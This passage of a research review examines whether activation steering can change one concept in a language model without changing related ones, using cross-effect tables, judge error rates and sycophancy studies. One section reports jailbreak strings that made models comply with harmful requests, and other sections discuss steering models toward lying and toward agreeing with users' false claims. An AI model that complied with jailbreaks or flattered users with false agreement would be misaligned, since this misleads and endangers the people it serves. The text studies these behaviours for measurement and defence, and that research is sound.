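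Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched the predictions about the target concept and the general damage. For each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the target concept was present. In the main experiments, the judge scored only the target concept, so these experiments don't test how steering affects other concepts. The words that became most likely under extreme steering suggest some effect on other concepts. Steering toward optimism promoted "cheerful" but also "religious", and steering toward lying promoted "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual".

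### Separating a concept from its own contrast texts

Papers on steering also call a single concept "separable" when the activations of its positive examples lie far from those of its negative examples. For warmth, these would be warm texts and cold texts. I'll call this *class separation*.

 It helps to predict whether steering toward warmth will work at all, but it doesn't involve empathy.

Braun measured class separation for 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. He built each steering vector from 250 pairs of examples, projected the positive and negative activations onto the line through their averages, and divided the gap between the averages by the spread within each group. On 500 other questions per dataset, steering had larger effects where the groups were better separated, and it shifted fewer answers away from the target behaviour. The share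 of answers shifted away ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

Steering also tended to work better when the difference vectors from the example pairs pointed in similar directions. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their average is shorter. In the datasets where steering worked best, a typical pair's difference vector was about twice as long as the average vector. In those where it worked worst, it was more than four times as long. If the difference vectors are about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the best datasets and less than 0.25 in the worst.

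Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this more widely, with 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two averages with the variance around them:

signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (variance of positives + variance of negatives)

They defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76 overall and 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

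To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations from feature directions they had chosen, so they knew the target's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features. A well-separated concept can therefore still overlap heavily with another. The artificial setup is easier than real examples, because the other features vary at random instead of appearing mainly alongside the target. If every warm character in a set of stories is also empathetic, the averages for warm and cold stories will probably move further apart. The signal-to-noise ratio could then rise even as the vector captures warmth alone less accurately.

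Both studies report correlations and note that a common cause could explain them. A model that represents a behaviour along one consistent direction would produce well-separated examples and be easy to steer, without either causing the other. Both studies also measured steering by the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so their results may not apply to tasks such as controlling the tone of a letter.

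Billa instead examined whether a concept is aligned with the model's output. He applied the final output layer directly to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. He compared this accuracy with the effect of steering for 24 pairs of answers, such as "metal" and "wood". The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is a floor effect, because concepts with almost no accuracy also had almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 in Llama-8B but only 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B.

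Three of the pairs in Gemma-2-2B are examples where accuracy alone is not enough. The rank in the table is the target word's position in the list of about 256,000 tokens that the output layer produces from the steering vector.

| Pair of answers | Accuracy | Rank of target word | Vector length | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
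| Solid / liquid | 0.21 | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| Even / odd | 0.27 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |

The output layer could read "even" and "odd" slightly better than "solid" and "liquid", but steering barely affected them. Billa explains this by the rank, since the vector for parity doesn't point toward the word it is supposed to promote. That is plausible, but the parity vector is also only about an eighth as long as the one for continents, and he added the vectors without rescaling them. Some of the difference may come from the parity vector being shorter, and repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would show how much.

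### Hard cases

So far we have assumed that there are two concepts to separate, but some pairs of words may name only one concept, and in other pairs only one concept can be separated from the other.

| Pair | Can a text express the first without the second? | The second without the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid, scared | Hardly | Hardly |
| Fear, terror | Yes | No |
| Deceiving, lying | Yes | No, on the usual definition |
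| Doctor, hospital | Yes | Yes |

The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are almost parallel, and it's hard to see what a lower cosine similarity would mean. A shop assistant can say "I'm afraid we're sold out" without being scared, so steering might make one word more common without the other. That would change the wording without changing the emotion. If an experiment seemed to make a character more afraid but no more scared, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the vectors or the scoring. Synonyms are therefore a useful control for experiments on selective steering.

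Terror may be little more than intense fear, in which case both lie along a single direction, with terror further out. A researcher could then produce fear without terror by steering less strongly, but could not produce terror without fear. This is consistent with the formula for token probabilities, under which a word with moderate log-odds, such as "uneasy", would peak at a lower steering strength than "terrified". If terror also includes things that ordinary fear lacks, such as paralysis, the two directions will also differ somewhat.

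On the usual definition, lying entails an intent to deceive, but people can deceive without lying. For example, a seller can truthfully say that a car passed its inspection and leave out that this was five years ago. Steering could therefore make a model more deceptive without making it lie more, but not the reverse. The cosine similarity between the two concepts' vectors can't represent this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Researchers have to steer toward each concept in turn, and if steering toward lying also increases deception, that doesn't mean the method has failed.

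Doctors and hospitals are different things that often appear together. Suppose that a doctor in a story adds (1, 0) to its activation and a hospital adds (0, 1), so the model keeps them entirely apart. If 80% of the stories about doctors take place in hospitals, compared with 20% of the contrast stories, the difference-in-means for "doctor" is

(1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

If the same percentages hold the other way round, the vector for "hospital" is (0.6, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is then 1.2 / 1.36, or 0.88, even though the underlying directions are perpendicular. If the stories covered all four combinations equally, including doctors on aeroplanes and hospitals without doctors, the cosine would be 0.

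The same could be true of warmth and empathy. Suppose 85% of warm stories and 15% of cold ones also showed empathy, and the same percentages held for warmth in stories with and without empathy. Two perpendicular directions of equal strength would then give a measured cosine of 0.94. Nobody has reported the actual percentages for these stories, and exactly perpendicular directions seem unlikely. But we can't tell from the measured cosine alone whether the overlap comes from how the model represents warmth and empathy or from how the writers combined them in the stories.

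### Why an attempt to separate two concepts fails

An attempt to separate two concepts can fail because of the concepts themselves, the way the model represents them, or the way that representation is estimated from examples. The concepts are the easiest to check, by asking people to write texts that express one without the other. People would struggle to do this for "afraid" and "scared", but they could show warmth without empathy, for instance by describing a cheerful host who hugs every guest and doesn't notice that one has been crying.

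It is harder to tell whether steering fails because the vector is poorly estimated or because the model's representation is unhelpful. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had average cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86, yet behaviours that steered well with one kind generally steered well with the others. He concludes that the problem is mainly the model's representation, which better examples can't fix.

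Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, give a reason to doubt that conclusion. They tested 20 concepts on three models of 2 to 70 billion parameters and found that the best layer for steering varied widely between concepts. Braun used the same layer for every behaviour, so some of his failures could come from an unsuitable layer. This would also fit his consistent results across prompts, because changing the prompt wouldn't fix a poor choice of layer.

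Robertson and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish removable error from a feature of the representation. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts with each of 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors. They define *granularity* as the average cosine between vectors from the same question divided by the average cosine over all pairs of vectors. If the first average is 0.8 and the second is 0.4, the granularity is 2, which means that different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question.

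Disagreement between prompts on the same question can often be removed, for example by grouping similar prompts before averaging. Scaling each difference vector to length 1 before averaging removes the influence of a few unusually long ones. Rotation between questions is harder to remove. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score the researchers found after searching over layers and strengths, and their improvements to the averaging did little for concepts with high granularity. This moderate correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation and, like those for the other predictors, doesn't establish a cause.

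If concept directions rotate between settings, averaging over those settings could also hide a difference between two concepts. Suppose the direction for warmth is (3, 1) in letters and (3, −1) in conversations, and the direction for empathy is (3, −1) in letters and (3, 1) in conversations. Both concepts then have the average vector (3, 0), so the cosine between the averages is 1. Within either setting, the cosine between the two concepts is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. More data would not separate the averages, but a vector built only from letters might steer letters selectively.

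Warmth and empathy are separable as concepts, so if steering toward warmth also raises empathy, the steering direction may have been poorly estimated. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers, with stories that vary warmth and empathy independently, before attributing the overlap to the model's representation.

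## How selective steering is measured

To test whether steering toward warmth is selective, a researcher has to measure both the warmth and the empathy of the steered text. Most published evaluations measure only the target concept and whether the text still makes sense, so they can't distinguish a vector that raises warmth alone from one that also raises empathy.

### The usual score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a scoring method that later work has adopted. A second language model acts as a judge and gives each steered answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2: c for how well it expresses the concept, r for its relevance to the prompt, and f for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

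score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer rated 2, 2 and 2 scores 2, and one rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. One rated 0, 2 and 2 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Wu and colleagues use separate ratings because a judge asked for one overall rating usually ignored a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The fluency rating keeps a string of disconnected warm words from scoring well.

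In the example below, a customer has written that a parcel hasn't arrived, and two invented vectors steer the reply toward warmth.

| Reply | Warmth | Relevance | Fluency | Score | Empathy (not scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: "Please send your order number." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector A: "How lovely to hear from you! Send me your order number and I'll gladly find your parcel." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
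| Vector B: "You poor thing, all that waiting must be so upsetting. Send me your order number, dear, and I'll find your parcel." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Vector B has a large cross-effect on empathy, but it gets the same perfect score as vector A. The relevance and fluency ratings don't reveal this effect, because an empathetic reply is fluent and on topic.

How researchers choose the strength can make this worse. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the one with the highest score on five prompts, and reported its score on five others. This guards against picking a strength that did well by luck, but it doesn't favor a lower strength that would leave empathy unchanged.

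Scherbakov and colleagues used an adapted version of this score for 1,035 of their 1,036 pairs of concepts, with 24 prompts per pair. They steered toward each pole in turn and gave the judge the pair's name and their written description of it. At the best layer and strength for each model, the mean score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b. A mean of 1.24 could come from 62% of answers being perfect and the rest scoring 0, or from nearly every answer being mediocre. Because the prompts were about the theme of each pair, unsteered answers could also earn points, so the researchers also report the improvement over unsteered answers. All of these figures cover only the target concept.

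Difference-in-means averaged only 0.239 in *AxBench*, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable because the models, judges, prompts and concepts all differed. SAE features averaged 0.165 there, and prompting the model averaged 0.894. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the SAE result, showing that SAE features could nearly match LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, if a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. Both papers rank methods by how well they produce the target, so the ranking could change if cross-effects counted.

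*AxBench* does include related concepts, called "hard negatives", in its separate test of whether a direction can detect a concept in text. But these are other senses of ambiguous words, and the instructions for generating them exclude any sense that overlaps with the target at all, so empathy could not be a hard negative for warmth.

### A table of cross-effects

The missing information fits in a table with a row for each steering direction and a column for each concept the judge rates. The benchmark RAVEL introduced a similar idea in 2024 for facts about entities. It tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. An intervention has to pass both halves of the test, known as *cause* and *isolate*. More recently, *STR* (2026), a paper on reducing the side effects of steering, also treats controlling the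 target and preserving everything else as separate requirements.

The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that express a concept.

| Steering toward | Warmth | Empathy | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +40 | +30 | +10 |
| Empathy | +12 | +48 | 0 |
| Flattery | +20 | +4 | +36 |

In a matrix of steered concepts against measured concepts, the diagonal contains the target effects and the other cells contain the cross-effects. Steering toward warmth raises empathy by 30 points, whereas steering toward empathy raises warmth by only 12. The cosine between the two vectors can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

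Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, propose two ways to summarise such a table. If E(i, j) is the change in concept j caused by steering toward concept i, then

feature selectivity of i = |E(i, i)| / sum of |E(i, j)| over the other concepts j

concept independence of i = |E(i, i)| / sum of |E(j, i)| over the other concepts j

Feature selectivity compares the target effect with the other effects in its row, so it is high if the direction for warmth changes little besides warmth. Concept independence compares the target effect with the other effects in its column, so it is high if directions for other concepts don't change warmth. Neither measure has an upper limit, and both use absolute values, so a fall in flattery counts as much as an equal rise.

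A third measure divides the target effect by the largest cross-effect in its row. If the largest cross-effect is below one percentage point, the divisor is set to one point:

ratio = |E(i, i)| / max(largest |E(i, j)|, 1 point)

If a weak vector raises warmth by 3 points and everything else by at most 0.1, this floor reduces its ratio from 30 to 3.

| Concept | Feature selectivity | Concept independence | Ratio to largest cross-effect |
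|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 40/40 = 1.0 | 40/32 = 1.25 | 40/30 = 1.3 |
| Empathy | 48/12 = 4.0 | 48/34 = 1.4 | 48/12 = 4.0 |
| Flattery | 36/24 = 1.5 | 36/10 = 3.6 | 36/20 = 1.8 |

In this example, empathy has the most selective direction, but directions for other concepts also change it a lot. The reverse is true of flattery. Someone who wants to add flattery would look at its selectivity of 1.5, while someone who wants to add warmth without flattery would look at the +10 in the first row.

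The choice of concepts also affects the measures differently. If the researcher added five more concepts and steering toward warmth changed each by 4 points, its selectivity would fall from 1.0 to 0.67, but its ratio to the largest cross-effect would stay at 1.3. Adding unrelated concepts that steering barely changes has little effect on either measure, so almost any direction can look selective if the table includes no closely related concepts.

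The choice of units also affects how steering effects compare across concepts. Suppose steering doubles the odds of each of two concepts appearing, one present in 50% of unsteered answers and the other in 2%. The first rises by 17 percentage points and the second by only 2. Mueller and colleagues use changes in log-odds, which are equal for the two concepts.

### How many answers a table needs

The ratio's denominator is the largest of several noisy estimates, so the ratio tends to be too low for selective vectors. Suppose a vector raises warmth by 40 points and has no effect on ten other concepts, each present in half of the answers. With 200 steered and 200 unsteered answers, each estimated change has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest apparent cross-effect will typically be about 9 points. The researcher would then report a ratio of about 4, although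 the true ratio is 40 when the denominator has a floor of 1 point.

Reducing the random error to one point would take about 5,000 answers per condition, or fewer if steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The one-point floor is therefore too low to protect small experiments from noise. A confidence interval for each table entry would be more informative than the ratio alone.

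The number of ratings also grows quickly with the number of concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues steered 1,035 pairs. Rating 24 answers per vector for every pair would take about 26 million ratings, at one layer and one strength. Rating each answer for only its ten nearest concepts would take about 250,000. But if the researcher picks those neighbours by cosine similarity, the table will omit any concept whose direction is distant by that measure but which later layers treat as similar.

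### Features that track one concept and change several

Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features on sentences with known concepts. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

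The features looked well separated when judged by correlations alone. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its target but would seldom change anything else.

To test that, they took each value, such as "past tense", found the feature most correlated with it, and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. The sums in the formulas left out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. The table gives the average scores for SAEs trained on data with little correlation between the concepts, with the best score for any value in brackets.

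| Type of SAE | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard type) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest coefficients) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| SSAE (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |

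A selectivity of 0.25 means that the cross-effects add up to four times the target effect. For a sentiment feature, eight values belong to other concepts, so the average cross-effect is half the target effect. The sum can count the same unintended change twice, since a shift from present to past tense affects both values. Still, tense and sentiment are unrelated, so a selective feature for one should hardly change the other.

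Training SAEs on data in which two values had a correlation of 0.9 had no consistent effect on selectivity. Such correlation might lead an SAE to learn a mixture of two concepts, for example if positive sentences are usually about science. For Top-K SAEs, average selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia-70M and rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma-2-2B.

When the researchers steered two features at once, the change in log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one separately (R² of 0.98 or higher), so interference between features doesn't explain the cross-effects either. Two features can act independently of each other and still both change the same concept.

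Mueller and colleagues suggest that the features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, as earlier research had found. Choosing a feature by its correlation with the input would then often pick the wrong one for steering. Their experiment is limited because it uses simple sentences and a strong push, and measures effects with probes on activations instead of ratings of generated text. It is good evidence that correlations can't establish selectivity, but its scores don't predict how well a warmth vector would work in a larger model.

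### Comparison directions of equal length

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so some changes in its text may not depend on the vector's direction. Researchers check for this by adding a random vector of the same length. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any concept's vector, so its effects show how general disturbance can change the text.

Scherbakov and colleagues used this control in an experiment on jailbreaks. They added optimised strings of text to harmful requests, which made the models more likely to comply. They then steered the models toward five safety-related concepts, such as refusing to help with bioweapons. An automatic grader rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

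| Model | No steering | Safety concepts, strength 0.5 | Random directions, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen3-8B, random directions produced about a third of the total reduction, presumably because the jailbreak strings depend on precise activations that any change can disrupt. Random directions had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also checked for unnecessary refusals, one likely cross-effect, by steering the models on 100 harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 0.6% of the time at strength 0.5, and the other two models never refused.

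A random direction is a weak control for selectivity because it doesn't resemble anything the model normally computes. Directions for other concepts or tasks are stricter controls. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared both kinds of control in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using *function vectors*, which represent a task instead of a concept. They built these vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 prompts that demonstrated the task correctly. The Qwen model's task was to turn present-tense verbs into past tense, and the Llama model's was to translate English into Spanish.

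The researchers then gave each model 64 new prompts with the example answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They measured how much each direction restored the model's preference for the correct answer. A result of 1 means the direction had the same effect as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at that layer and all later ones.

In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, lower than three other directions of the same length, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction scored 0.175, so comparing the intended vector with that direction alone would make it seem fairly specific to its task. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824, and the four comparison directions ranged from −0.316 to 0.085.

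Two of the three stronger directions in Qwen came from differences between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success isn't surprising. The third was the function vector for a different task, and its success is hard to explain if steering is selective. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, so their results don't show whether Qwen is generally less selective than Llama. To test warmth the same way, one would add vectors for empathy, formality and cheerfulness, each as long as the warmth vector, and check whether they make the answers just as warm.

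### Changing the answer letters

Multiple-choice tests take less work than rating free text, but steering may change which letter a model chooses without changing its judgment. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from one label toward another, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they kept the directions fixed and changed which label each letter stood for.

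Suppose a direction points from taboo toward expected, and A, rather than C, now stands for expected. Steering should favour A if it changes the model's judgment, but should still favour C if the direction merely encodes the letter. The table shows averages over four models and three directions. Each number is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative, minus the effect of random directions of equal length.

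| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Steering followed the letter more than the meaning under all five new letter assignments, and under two of them it pushed the model slightly away from the intended meaning. The same directions would have looked highly successful if they had been evaluated only with the original letters.

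Gao and colleagues isolated a letter component that made up only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect. Directions taken from activations recorded at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, had almost no letter effect. Directions built from stories should avoid this problem, since they involve no answer letters.

The result doesn't hold for every model and dataset. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, steering followed the meaning more than the letter in Qwen2.5-7B, but not in the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about actions, steering followed the meaning overall. But the researchers steered at middle layers on that dataset and at later layers on NormBank. The letter effect on NormBank was also weak at middle layers, so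 either the layer or the dataset could explain the difference.

The assignment of letters to answers also affects the measured cross-effects. If A is always the warm answer in one set of questions and the empathetic answer in another, a direction that merely favours A will seem to raise both warmth and empathy. If the empathetic answer is always B, the same direction will seem to raise warmth and lower empathy. Randomising the letters separately for each question removes this artefact from the average.

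Claims about selective control of a model's writing need to be tested on free text, because multiple-choice answers may not predict what the model writes. In two Llama 2 models, Gao and colleagues retested three steering directions published by Panickssery and colleagues. The direction for refusal greatly increased the preference for the refusing answer but didn't increase refusal in free text. The direction for sycophancy slightly reduced the preference for the sycophantic answer but made the free text more sycophantic.

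### Several strengths

A cross-effect table covers only one steering strength, and the comparison can change at other strengths. In the invented example below, warmth approaches its maximum while empathy can still rise.

| Strength | Change in warmth | Change in empathy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +30 | +10 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | +60 | +25 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | +65 | +45 | 1.4 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0.25 to 0.5 raises warmth by 5 points but changes empathy by 20. Comparing two vectors at the same strength can therefore be unfair, since the weaker one may appear more selective only because it has less effect. It is fairer to set each vector's strength so that both raise warmth by the same amount, and then compare the changes in empathy.

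Very strong steering can also hide cross-effects by degrading the text. Scherbakov and colleagues flagged answers in which more than 30% of the three-word sequences were repeats. At strength 0.5, they flagged 47.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers when steering toward the second concept in each pair and 16.6% when steering toward the first. The figures for gemma-2-9b were 1.9% and 0.6%. A reply that keeps repeating "I do not have any" expresses little empathy, so it lowers the measured cross-effect without showing that the steering is more selective. A cross-effect table should therefore include fluency at each strength.

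The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations for correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to the length of that difference. Their specificity at full strength may therefore be weak evidence of how specific steering with smaller vectors would be.

### Judges that confuse neighbouring concepts

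Every measure of cross-effects depends on a judge that can distinguish the concepts. If a judge often mistakes warmth for empathy, a steering vector that changes only warmth will appear to change empathy too.

Suppose that steering turns 50% of answers from neutral to warm and doesn't change how many are empathetic. The judge wrongly labels 5% of neutral answers as empathetic, but 40% of answers that are warm without being empathetic. The apparent rise in empathy is then

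50 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 17.5 percentage points

All of it comes from the judge. More answers would make this estimate more precise without making it any more correct.

Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know its error rates, but a single overall rate isn't enough. In the same example, suppose 10% of answers are truly empathetic both before and after steering, and half of those are also warm. Steering raises the share of answers that are warm but not empathetic from 20% to 70%. The judge recognises 90% of answers that are empathetic but not warm, and 95% of those that are both. It would label 21% of answers as empathetic before steering and 38% after.

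The standard correction is

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Among the unsteered answers, the judge's false-positive rate is 12.8% and its detection rate is 92.5%. Correcting for these rates gives the correct 10% before steering, but an incorrect 32% afterwards. The correction fails because steering produced many more of the kind of answers that the judge gets wrong. Researchers need separate error rates for texts that are warm, empathetic, both and neither, and they should also check those rates on steered text.

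None of the work on steering described here reports such a test for neighbouring concepts. Gao and colleagues did compare their three judges with human raters on 180 answers, and the judges' median ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.927. This supports using the judges to measure a single behaviour, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish that behaviour from a similar one. If sycophantic answers in the sample were also the warmest, a judge that rated only warmth could still correlate well with human ratings of sycophancy.

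A better test would use texts that vary the two concepts independently, such as one about a cheerful host who doesn't notice a crying guest and another about a counsellor who understands a client's grief but speaks coldly. Several people would rate every text for both concepts without knowing how it was produced. Their disagreements would also matter, because a judge can't be expected to separate the concepts where people disagree about the distinction.

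Classifiers can replace the judge when a concept has clear labels. Mueller and colleagues trained probes for tense, voice, sentiment and domain, and confirmed that each was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. A judge of warmth and empathy would need to separate those two concepts in the same way, but this is easier to establish for grammar-generated sentences, because researchers know the correct labels in advance. A probe that works on ordinary activations may also make mistakes on heavily steered ones.

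## Which related concepts have been steered separately, and which have not

Researchers have steered some related behaviours separately but failed with others, even when a probe could tell them apart. In three language models, steering increased agreement with users' mistakes but barely changed praise. In a speech model, steering toward anger or surprise mostly produced a happy voice. Larger surveys found that steering toward one behaviour usually changes many others.

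### Agreement, false agreement and praise

"Sycophancy" can mean flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether steering can change one without the other, and whether agreeing with a mistake is separate from agreeing with a true claim. They used questions with known answers. A user might say, for example, that they believe 18 − 12 is 5, and ask what the model thinks. Each response then falls into one of four groups:

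| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim is true | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
| User's claim is false | Sycophantic agreement | Correct disagreement |

The researchers also varied praise independently of agreement, adding remarks such as "That was such an insightful question" to some responses. Praise therefore occurred as often with agreement as without it, so the two did not overlap the way doctors and hospitals did in the earlier example.

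Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the model could reliably answer when the user offered no opinion, because a model that would answer 5 to 18 − 12 anyway isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with a user who says 5. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next best one, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

They took similar care with praise, varying the wording and including remarks that resemble praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate". They introduced the user as a professor, for example of mathematics at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would almost certainly be insincere. The nine datasets covered arithmetic, cities, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers and general facts.

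### How the two kinds of agreement diverge

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between responses with and without it, using activations at the end of the response. They then found the main direction shared by the nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

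The early layers distinguish agreement from disagreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier using early layers mistook fewer than 1% of agreeing responses for disagreement, but it mislabelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine ones as sycophantic. With late layers, the last two error rates fell to 7% and 6%.

A toy model shows what a cosine near zero means here. Let the first entry of each activation be 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and let the second be t if the user's claim is true and −t if it is false. With equal numbers of all four kinds of response, subtracting the average of the other three gives

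sycophantic agreement: (1, −t) − (1/3, t/3) = (2/3, −4t/3)

genuine agreement: (1, t) − (1/3, −t/3) = (2/3, 4t/3)

cosine = (1 − 4t²) / (1 + 4t²)

If the layer doesn't represent whether the claim is true, t is 0 and the cosine is 1. As t grows, the cosine falls, reaching 0 at t = 0.5, where true and false claims are as far apart as agreement and disagreement. But both directions have the same first entry, which accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Their dot product is zero only because the second entries have opposite signs, so their product cancels that of the first entries.

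The cosine of 0.07 is therefore compatible with a large agreement component in both directions. It could also arise without the model representing sycophancy as such, if the model represents agreement and whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the later layers as encoding a latent distinction between the two behaviours, which is consistent with either possibility.

### Steering the three behaviours

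The table shows how much steering with each direction changes the results in three models, in percentage points averaged over layers. A layer counts as selective if steering there changes the target by at least 3 points and by at least three times the largest cross-effect, which is counted as one point if it is smaller than that.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target | Largest cross-effect | Selective layers |
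|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

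Steering is least selective in Llama. The praise direction has by far the largest effect on its target, but it also changes one of the two kinds of agreement by 7.9 points, more than the direction for sycophantic agreement changes its own target. The effect on praise is still about five times as large, but the side effect could be a problem for a developer who wants more praise without any change in accuracy.

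The results for the two kinds of agreement are less convincing than the small cross-effects suggest. Half of the users' claims were true, and the model knew all the answers, so without steering, genuine agreement was already close to its 50% maximum and sycophantic agreement was near zero. The researchers steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement because the rates could change much only in those directions.

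A single direction for agreeing with the user could produce the same pattern. Pushing toward agreement would make the model accept false claims, but genuine agreement could not rise because it was already at its maximum. Pushing away from agreement would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement could not fall because it was already at zero. Either way, the cross-effect would be close to zero even though one direction controlled both behaviours.

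The separation of praise from agreement doesn't have this problem, because a praise direction that also increased agreement would have raised the rate of sycophantic agreement. Its weakness is that the researchers measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier then labeled negative, neutral or positive. This shows that steering changed which adjectives the model chose, but not that its answers to ordinary questions became more flattering.

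### Sycophancy on harder questions

A more difficult benchmark provides better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable. It contains 2,451 questions on common misconceptions, and in each the user offers an answer, such as that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't filter these questions by what the model knew. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's responses agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one, so steering could raise or lower either rate.

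| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Toward sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Toward genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

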